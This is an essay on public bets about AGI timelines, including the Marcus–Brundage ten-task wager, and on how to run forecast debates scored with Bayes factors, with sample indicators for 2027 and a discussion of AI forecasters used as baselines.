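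Marcus has had less luck finding an opponent for larger sums. In 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would probably exist by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that it wouldn't. Musk would win if AI could do three of five tasks: understand films, understand novels, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write long programs without bugs, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. Other people added money until the pool reached $500,000, but Musk did not reply, according to *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022). In 2024 Musk predicted AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered a new bet, which an investor raised to $10 million, according to Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*.

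Wadhwa and Marcus thought Musk should either take the 2022 bet or admit that his predictions were off-the-cuff hunches. But they also called half a million dollars "chump change" for him, so he may have ignored a bet he expected to win because he had little to gain from it. By January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 per cent chance that at least three of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. If they are right, Musk passed up a good bet, and his silence in 2022 was poor evidence of whose forecast was better.

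### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

Marcus and Brundage kept four of the five tasks from 2022 for their bet. They dropped the cooking task, because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics, and added six new ones.

| Task | What the judges may disagree about |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | How to test whether AI knows when to laugh |
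| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | How many wrong answers "reliably" allows |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without obvious hallucinations | Whether a small false detail is "obvious" |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Which games to try, and whether very fast practice counts |
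| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Whom the brief has to persuade |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Whether any program that long is free of bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Literary merit, and how much editing people may do |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Whether a script can qualify before anyone has filmed it |
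| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Importance, which may take decades to become clear |
| Translate proofs from mathematical papers into a form that a computer can check | Which papers to use |

By December 2026 AI was probably closest to succeeding at the tasks that resemble existing tests. Language models had beaten most forecasters' expectations on QuALITY, the benchmark for understanding long texts, by mid-2025, and forecasters on Metaculus had already given AI a 99 per cent chance of managing the task of understanding a novel before 2030. Persuasion is the easy part of writing legal briefs, since AI systems can out-persuade elite debaters. Accurate citation is harder, because language models put invented citations into the drafts of the RAND review, and a single invented case would spoil a brief. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by the bet's deadline.

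AI's estimated contribution to the pace of work at Anthropic suggests that it has advanced quickly in programming. But a company can profit from code that engineers later correct, while the bet requires code that needs no correction. The olympiad gold medal is also indirect evidence for the last task, which involves translating other people's proofs rather than finding new ones.

The last task also shows how much the passing mark matters. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that rely mostly on results already in formal libraries, and proposed a test in which the AI must translate all 20 papers, drawn from different fields. An AI with an independent 95 per cent chance of translating each paper would pass 36 per cent of the time. It would need almost 97 per cent on each paper to have an even chance of passing.

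Brundage needs AI to do at least eight of the ten tasks on the list, so it must do at least one of the three that involve books, screenplays and discoveries. If it fails at one of the other seven, it must do two of those three. The bet may well depend on whether a panel thinks a novel is good enough for a Pulitzer. One reader commented that these three tasks go beyond what he would expect of AGI. If he is right, Brundage could be right about AGI and still lose.

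The judges, whom both men must approve, have wide discretion. They may take months and consult anyone. They don't need to see AI do a task, only to conclude that AI could have done it by the deadline with about a million dollars' worth of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This protects Brundage if nobody bothers to build an obituary writer, but the judges may then have to forecast what such a project would have achieved. The terms also rule out ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task, so the judges will have to decide how much tailoring is acceptable.

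Even some of the forecasts with the earliest AGI dates fall well short of the probability Brundage needs to break even, about 91 per cent. AI that surpasses top experts would almost certainly win the bet for him, but in November the AI Futures Project put the chance of such AI existing before 2028 at 65 per cent at most. Less capable AI could also win it, but that possibility would have to add at least 26 percentage points to make the odds fair.

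### When the winner has no use for the money

Someone who expects AGI soon has a particular reason to refuse a bet on it. If he wins, AI will have made everyone rich or taken over, and money may be worth little to him. If he loses, he has to pay while he still needs the money.

A reader of Kokotajlo's 2023 dialogue with Erdil and Cotra offered him two bets of €10,000, and he declined both. The first was on energy use, because the reader had calculated from Kokotajlo's forecasts that consumption in 2027 should be about 32 times the 2023 level. Kokotajlo answered that he expected hardly any of the growth to come before superintelligence, and that he and the reader probably had the same median for 2027. The second bet was at even money on superintelligence by the end of 2028, slightly after Kokotajlo's own median. He declined it because money before AGI was worth much more to him than money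 afterwards.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a forecaster thinks he has a 70 per cent chance of winning an even-money bet, but expects a dollar to be worth a tenth as much to him if he wins. For each dollar he stakes, his expected gain is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7 cents, and his expected loss is 30 cents. He would need odds of more than 4 to 1 to accept a bet he expects to win. Brundage's terms have the same problem. If a dollar is worth half as much to Brundage once AI can do the ten tasks, his break-even probability rises from 91 to 95 per cent.

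Paying in advance removes part of the problem, because both payments happen while money is still useful. Kokotajlo suggested that the reader could give him $10,000 immediately, and he would return $20,000 in 2028 unless AGI had arrived. But repaying double after four years is equivalent to borrowing at 19 per cent a year. A bank might lend him $10,000 at 5 per cent, and he would then owe only about $12,200. A forecaster who expects never to repay has no reason to prefer the more expensive loan.

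The sceptic must also trust someone who expects the debt to become meaningless and who may have spent the money by the time it is due. In one such bet, a sceptic paid €10,000 to a man who thought AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years, and who promised to repay double, plus inflation, if it didn't. Onlookers asked whether the man would have the money to repay him, and suggested that borrowing against his house would have cost less.

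Refusing a bet on AGI is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster doubts his own prediction. His other financial decisions may be more revealing, as buying options would have been in Simmons's case. Kokotajlo said that his family had left a student loan unpaid and that he had financed a car for as long as possible, because he did not expect to have to pay the money back. However, many people with no opinion about AI also delay repaying their debts. Kokotajlo had also made several bets with advance payment, worth about $1,000 in total, and described them as irrational gestures to show that he was serious.

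Bets on events well before AGI avoid the difficulty, because the winner can still spend the money. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who doubted short timelines, offered such a bet in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, and two people accepted. In a November 2022 update to the post, Barnett wrote that he would probably lose and had changed his views. He conceded the following March, and Besiroglu conceded in December 2023. Yet in 2025 Besiroglu still forecast AGI in 2045 or later. That forecast was consistent with losing the bet, because impressive results in the early 2020s don't show how hard the remaining problems are. A bet on a later milestone would be better evidence about the date of AGI, but the closer the milestone is to AGI, the less reason the winner has to care about being paid.

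## How to run a moderated forecast debate that yields information

An organiser can get both reasons and a result from a debate by having debaters give probabilities for a set of near-term events before they argue, then scoring those probabilities once the outcomes are known. Most debates produce no such result. A bet does, but without the reasons, and this procedure doesn't require anyone to stake money. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk came close to this design, but it dealt mainly with catastrophe, and no debate about AI timelines seems to have used the full procedure.

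### Existing proposals

Conjecture, an AI safety company, made a standing offer to debate AI risk and progress in public, normally live on YouTube or Twitch, with priority for people with a large following. One suggested topic was how far away existentially dangerous AI is. Conjecture argued that public debate filters out weak arguments and forces people to stay consistent or adjust their beliefs to new evidence. But the offer did not ask for forecasts, and debaters can only be caught in an inconsistency if they have said something specific. One reader replied that public debates very rarely converge on the truth, and suggested private discussions with a public summary, or adversarial collaborations with a written report.

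An online forum holds week-long debates in which members place themselves on a slider between "disagree" and "agree". Its organiser considered a debate week on the statement "AGI by 2028 is more likely than not" but ran a quick poll instead, because a slider is a poor way to map a forecast. The replies showed the problem. One member gave AGI about a 40 per cent chance and marked weak disagreement, but admitted that full disagreement was arguably correct, since 40 per cent is not "more likely than not". The member then said that 50 per cent or more would be fair under the poll's linked definition, which they had not read.

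In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues propose that independent researchers test influential forecasting models rather than people. The researchers would challenge each model's core assumptions, vary them to see how far the predicted date moves, and compare predictions with outcomes as they arrive. The review does not call for a debate, but these tests would give debaters specific assumptions and results to argue about. Sarma and colleagues also say that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, and that knowing this is more useful than consensus.

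Metaculus once considered an annual event at which organisers would test the most general AI systems on tasks that developers had not seen, and forecasters would answer questions that resolve within a year. Such an event would produce outcomes but no arguments. A reader objected that well-publicised scores might encourage developers to advance AI faster.

Some sceptics would refuse to debate extinction but might agree to debate dated events. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which Narayanan and Kapoor republished in October 2026, argues that nobody's probability of human extinction is based on a validated model. They don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

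Also in October, Scott Alexander described challenging the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Many podcasters and debating societies offered to host it, but Pinker declined, saying that live debates are confrontational and don't seek truth. He sent four written arguments instead. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed with him about live debates and answered in writing. He also quoted Pinker's past remarks, including one from 2023 about the AI of the day, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander thinks later models have refuted this remark, but it includes no measure, date or probability, so even in a written debate readers can't score how wrong it was.

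### Choosing debaters and recording their forecasts

An organiser should choose debaters whose stated probabilities for events in the coming year differ most, because an outcome can't show who forecast it better if both gave it the same probability. Conjecture's preference for people with reach doesn't select for this difference. However, the two people who disagree most may be unknown and attract few viewers.

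The organiser needs comparable statements from all the candidates. Alexander's *My AI Opinions* is a good model. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. He separately estimates the time from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs, with a 25 per cent chance of less than three years and a 50 per cent chance of less than ten. He also lists what could make AGI arrive earlier or later, such as a shortage of computing power around 2028. A candidate could write half a page like this in about an hour.

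Both sides then agree on definitions. Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by a timeline, including the time until AI has particular abilities, until it has taken over AI research, and until human decisions can no longer change the course of events. Settling on one takes time and narrows the subject, but otherwise the debaters may answer different questions.

They also have to decide what happens to their forecasts if companies deliberately slow down, which is a real possibility for 2027. Dario Amodei has called for a voluntary slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Cancelling the questions if a slowdown happens can penalize the better forecaster.

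Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the technology is ready for AGI by 2028, and that companies would pause in 80 per cent of the cases where it is ready and never otherwise. There is no pause in 60 per cent of all cases, and AGI arrives in 10 per cent. If only the cases without a pause count, AGI arrives in one in six of them. A forecaster who correctly says that the technology has a 50 per cent chance of being ready will therefore do worse on average than one who says 17 per cent. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes the same flaw in questions about elections and the economy. If a bad economy helps one party to win, the economy may be worse after that party's victories even though the party did it no harm.

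It is safer for each debater to give two probabilities. The first is the probability that the event will happen, allowing for possible pauses in AI development, and the organiser scores it. The second assumes that nobody slows down. It isn't scored, but it helps to explain the debater's view of the technology.

Next, each debater gives the moderator a probability for every date and event, without seeing the other's answers. Carlini (2024) notes in *You should forecast the future of AI* that it is hard to remember what one thought impossible a few years ago. He adds that people with very confident opinions about AI today would have been just as confident five years earlier. Recording the figures takes an afternoon and prevents the debaters from claiming afterwards that they expected whatever happened.

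### Finding cruxes and agreeing on a test

Each side should then summarise the other's case and revise the summary until the other side accepts it. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' summary left out a claim, and this step would probably have caught the omission. It may take several days, and skilled debaters may resent it because it removes easy targets.

The moderator can now look for cruxes, which takes a lot of work. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and 3 superforecasters about AI risk. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change participants' minds, about three per interview.

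Some cruxes about timelines have already been published. The AI Futures Project used to predict the arrival of the Automated Coder mainly from METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls the weaknesses of this method "huge". Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend should bend upwards as computing power and algorithms improve, which can change the predicted date enormously.

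Their favourite alternative uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They subtract one from the uplift, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extend the trend. For example, an uplift of 3 leaves a remainder of 2. Four doublings raise that to 32, for an uplift of 33.

A debate could usefully spend an hour on how much such speed-ups matter. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier. Yet METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The employees may have overestimated their gains, or something other than their work may limit progress. These two explanations have very different implications for 2027.

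Forecasters also disagree about which models to count. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that a sceptic who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, but otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, but outsiders cannot test those models.

The debaters turn the best cruxes into questions about early indicators. Each question needs a deadline, a source, and a rule for what happens if the source publishes nothing. Both sides then give their probabilities privately, and the moderator drops any question on which they agree. Writing a good question takes hours, and many will be dropped.

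An arbiter has to settle whatever the rules don't cover. Sempere (2023), in *AI safety forecasting questions*, suggests a "resolution council" that would use its judgment on questions with no clear source. A council makes more interesting questions possible, but debaters then have to predict its opinions too. An organiser who recruited "good forecasters" for the council could also favour one side by accident. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that his own forecasting group is relatively bullish about AI, while the forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute selected for its tournament were more bearish. It would be fairer for each debater to choose one member and for those two members to choose a third.

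An arbiter cannot make up for evidence that a company withholds. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Debaters who want to use METR's next estimate as an indicator should agree beforehand to accept the published figure, even if they cannot see how METR reached it.

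### Writing first, then meeting

The main debate should begin in writing and last perhaps a month, so that both sides have time to check sources. The moderator should limit both the words and the factual claims in each round, since audiences tend to reward quantity. A moderator can also keep the exchange on the subject. Alexander, for example, told Pinker that he would first answer Pinker's arguments and then move on to "directly impugning your honor". The drawback of a written debate is that few people will read it.

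A live session of about two hours can then cover only the points still in dispute. The moderator can repeat awkward questions that debaters could ignore in writing. The session also gives the public a reason to pay attention. Live debate favours fluent speakers, so the audience should not vote on who won.

After the debate, the debaters privately give their probabilities again, with a reason for each change. The moderator asks once more after three months, which takes almost no effort and gives the effect of a good performance time to fade. If the forecasts have moved closer together, the reasons will help readers tell whether the debaters exchanged evidence or were just being polite.

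The organiser then publishes everything, including the original forecasts, the accepted summaries, the rules and the debaters' financial interests. The reasoning is as important as the numbers. AI as Normal Technology argues that probabilities have no authority by themselves, and that officials who act on them must be able to explain them to the public. Full publication will deter some good candidates, especially employees of AI companies.

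Finally, the organiser scores all the forecasts on dates set in advance. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods did not work especially well but who heavily advertised his more successful predictions. Scoring every forecast on a fixed date makes such selective advertising harder. When planning an event, it is easy to forget that the organiser must still be around and have money to do the scoring.

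The choice of scoring rule can matter a lot for rare events. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 2 per cent every year has a slightly worse record than one who says zero. If it happens in the fiftieth year, the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors, gives the first forecaster 0.98 and the second 1.00, nearly equal scores even though the second had called the event impossible. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for saying zero if the event happens, and differences between logarithmic scores convert directly into Bayes factors. It is the better choice here, provided that the debaters know never to say 0 or 100 per cent.

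This procedure would probably take each debater dozens of hours, as the adversarial collaboration did, so the organiser should expect to pay them.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose Ann gives an event a 50 per cent chance and Ben gives it 20 per cent, roughly what Kokotajlo and Erdil gave an intelligence explosion in November 2026. If it happens, the Bayes factor is 50 ÷ 20, or 2.5, in Ann's favour. If it doesn't, the factor is 80 ÷ 50, or 1.6, in Ben's favour. Neither result is strong enough evidence to choose between the two forecasters.

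With several independent events, the factors multiply. Adding their base-2 logarithms is easier and measures the evidence in bits, where one bit is a factor of 2. In this example, an event that happens gives Ann 1.32 bits, and one that doesn't gives Ben 0.68.

If Ann's probabilities are correct, half of such events will happen, and her average gain per question is 0.5 × 1.32 − 0.5 × 0.68, or 0.32 bits. If Ben's are correct, one in five will happen, and his average gain is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or 0.28 bits. Odds of 20 to 1 are 4.32 bits, so reaching them would take about 13 questions if Ann is right and about 16 if Ben is.

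The number depends heavily on how far apart the forecasts are.

| Ann and Ben's forecasts | Factor for Ann if it happens | Factor for Ben if it does not | Questions needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 4 | 4 | About 4 |
| 50% and 20% | 2.5 | 1.6 | About 13 or 16 |
| 10% and 2% | 5 | 1.09 | About 36 or 58 |
| 50% and 40% | 1.25 | 1.2 | About 150 |

Small gaps between forecasts help to explain why 38 resolved questions left experts and superforecasters about level in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

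The figures in the table are also averages, and luck can delay the result. With 13 questions, Ann will be at least 20 to 1 ahead only if seven or more of the events happen. Even if her probabilities are exactly right, she has only an even chance of that. With 40 questions, whichever of the two is right has a better than 90 per cent chance of being at least that far ahead.

This assumes that the questions are independent, but most questions about AI in 2027 depend on how quickly the same few models improve. Suppose that 2027 will be either a fast year, in which each event on the list has an 80 per cent chance, or a slow year, in which each has a 10 per cent chance. Ann and Ben disagree only about which kind of year it will be. Ann thinks a fast year has a probability of four in seven, and Ben thinks one in seven. Ann therefore gives each event exactly a 50 per cent chance, and Ben gives each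 20 per cent.

In a fast year, 12 of the 15 events might happen. That result would favour Ann by at most 4 to 1, because it is evidence only that the year was fast, which she thought four times as likely as Ben did. Multiplying the factors as though the events were independent would wrongly put her ahead by about 14,500 to 1. A slow year would favour Ben by at most 2 to 1. Another hundred questions of the same kind would not change either limit, so Ann and Ben could not reach 20 to 1 in 2027.

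A moderator can avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly by asking each forecaster how their probability for one event would change if others on the list happened. In the example, if one event happens, Ann should raise her probability for a second event from 50 to 74 per cent, and Ben should raise his from 20 to 50. If the second event also happens, it favours Ann by only 1.48 to 1. Together the two events favour her by 3.7 to 1, rather than the 6.25 to 1 they would give if treated as independent.

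Varying the questions helps more than adding more of them. A list that covers AI research, unfamiliar tasks, revenue and employment is more likely to reveal separate disagreements than a list of fifteen benchmark scores. Questions about later years also help, but only to the extent that the debaters still disagree about those years after seeing the 2027 results.

### Five sample indicators for 2027

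The events below are drafts for a debate held around the end of 2026. None had happened by early December.

| Event in 2027 | Situation in late 2026 | Main crux |
|---|---|---|
| METR or another agreed assessor estimates that an AI company's models are improving at least 3 times as fast as before October 2025 | 1.9 times at Anthropic, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Takeoff |
| Outside assessors with access to an AI company report that AI carries out more than half of its research projects without human direction | Human researchers remained in control at Anthropic | Takeoff |
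| One general AI system matches the average human beginner in at least eight of ten newly commissioned video games, after one hour of play in each | The games do not exist yet | Capability |
| Anthropic reports revenue of more than $50 billion for the third quarter of 2027 | $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Diffusion |
| Average American employment of customer service representatives is at least 10% lower in 2027 than in 2026, in official figures | The comparison covers 2027 | Diffusion |

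The threshold of 3 for the first event is just above METR's interval, so that a small correction to the 2026 estimate would be unlikely to trigger it. The debaters could also forecast thresholds of 2, 5 and 10. Harford describes a similar range of thresholds in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters ranging from a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. People can observe the smaller losses and might learn something from them about the larger ones. But the outcomes at different thresholds are closely correlated, so four thresholds do not count as four independent questions.

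The event about research projects adapts a suggestion by Sarma and colleagues, who think planners should drop the assumptions behind long timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50 per cent of AI research. "Without human direction" needs a stricter definition before anyone forecasts it. It could mean that no person makes a decision between the choice of research question and the finished result. This event overlaps with the one about pace, and both may go unresolved if companies refuse access. A debate should probably give the pair less weight than it would give two unrelated questions.

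Commissioning new games is expensive, but it answers the objection that an AI has practised on similar ones for millions of rounds. It also tests transfer, the ability that Erdil stressed in 2023. The organisers should try the games on the best available models before fixing the question and make them harder if any model already passes. They would have to keep the final versions secret from developers, as Metaculus planned for its annual tests.

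Revenue is easy to check because Anthropic went public on 19 November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), so its published accounts should supply the figure. The threshold is about three times the level of a year earlier. Lifland and colleagues use revenue as one way to predict the Automated Coder, but a sceptic could attribute high revenue to the success of an ordinary product. The question is useful only if the sceptic gives it a lower probability beforehand than the other debater does.

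The employment question tests Narayanan's claim that jobs will adapt gradually. A 10 per cent fall could also come from a recession or from companies moving work abroad, so both sides should say in advance how much such a fall would change their minds. Steady employment would not count against someone who expects AGI in 2027 but slow adoption.

The list leaves out mathematics because famous problems have become poor indicators. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who had listed a proof as a milestone for 2027 would have had to replace it before the year began. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz warns that AI will gain abilities in ways people had not considered. A list written in December may miss the most informative event of the following year, so the debaters should write a second set of questions in the summer.

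### AI forecasters as a neutral baseline

Without a baseline, a comparison between two debaters can hide that both are wrong. Suppose Ann gives 20 independent events a 50 per cent chance each, Ben gives them 20 per cent, and seven happen. Ann is ahead by less than 1.4 to 1, which looks like a draw. But a third forecaster who had said 35 per cent each time would be ahead of Ann by 2.5 to 1 and of Ben by 3.4 to 1.

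A team of superforecasters could provide one, but Alexander says that hiring them costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI forecasters are much cheaper. Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that they are usually general models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides them through a long research process. He now considers them at least as good as the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions.

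Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs with questions from prediction markets and public databases. Epoch AI points out that the models can't have learned the answers in training, because the events have not happened yet. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* notes that the margins of error overlap substantially, and that the results fit the models matching superforecasters better than surpassing them.

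Good Judgment, which has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI systems have even matched human forecasters. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares the latest AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. More important for timelines, its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. A good record on next month's events is weak evidence of skill at predicting events in 2035.

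The market questions raise another doubt, because forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that, by 11 August 2026, 442 of them had scored worse than that price and none had clearly beaten it. The indicators in a debate would have no market price for an AI to start from unless the organiser opened a market on them.

Forecasting contests between people and AI systems have had mixed results. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters scored higher than bots in four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025 and still led individual bots on Metaculus's leaderboard. But AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in early September 2026, according to *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Hürriyet Daily News). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster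 who works with one of the AI companies involved, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. He says an AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, though it sometimes misapplies probability or is too confident in its reasoning.

AI forecasters have done worse on AI itself. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that year. If this bias persists, an AI baseline will look neutral but be closer to the sceptic's forecasts. An organiser should therefore publish the baseline's past errors on AI questions alongside its forecasts.

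Long-range questions can also be circular. Alexander asked an AI forecaster whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave a probability of 7 per cent and called this an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". A timeline debate is about whether that acceleration will happen before 2040, but the forecast included no separate probability for it.

AI systems are also weak on conditional questions, which a moderator needs to find cruxes. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought that AI still trailed top superforecasters on them. Alexander reports in *Open Thread 461* that the company Cassi has since told him it is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them. The Institute is trying to use a computer strategy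 game to measure the related skill of predicting causes, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which they can't do with real events.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. An AI forecaster built on Claude would not be independent when predicting Anthropic's revenue or rate of progress. Using several forecasters built on different companies' models would reduce this problem but not remove it, since all those companies gain or lose from beliefs about AI timelines. The organiser could also include a simple rule that extends the existing trend, which is free and does not rely on any AI company's model.

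AI systems may be more useful for writing questions than for answering them. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, told Hürriyet Daily News that the most advanced models can formulate their own questions about the future. An organiser could have a model draft a hundred possible indicators, ask both debaters for a quick probability on each, and develop the dozen on which their answers differ most. A different model could then check the wording for ways a question might resolve against its intended meaning. The debaters would still need to read the final versions themselves, because their forecasts will be judged by that wording.
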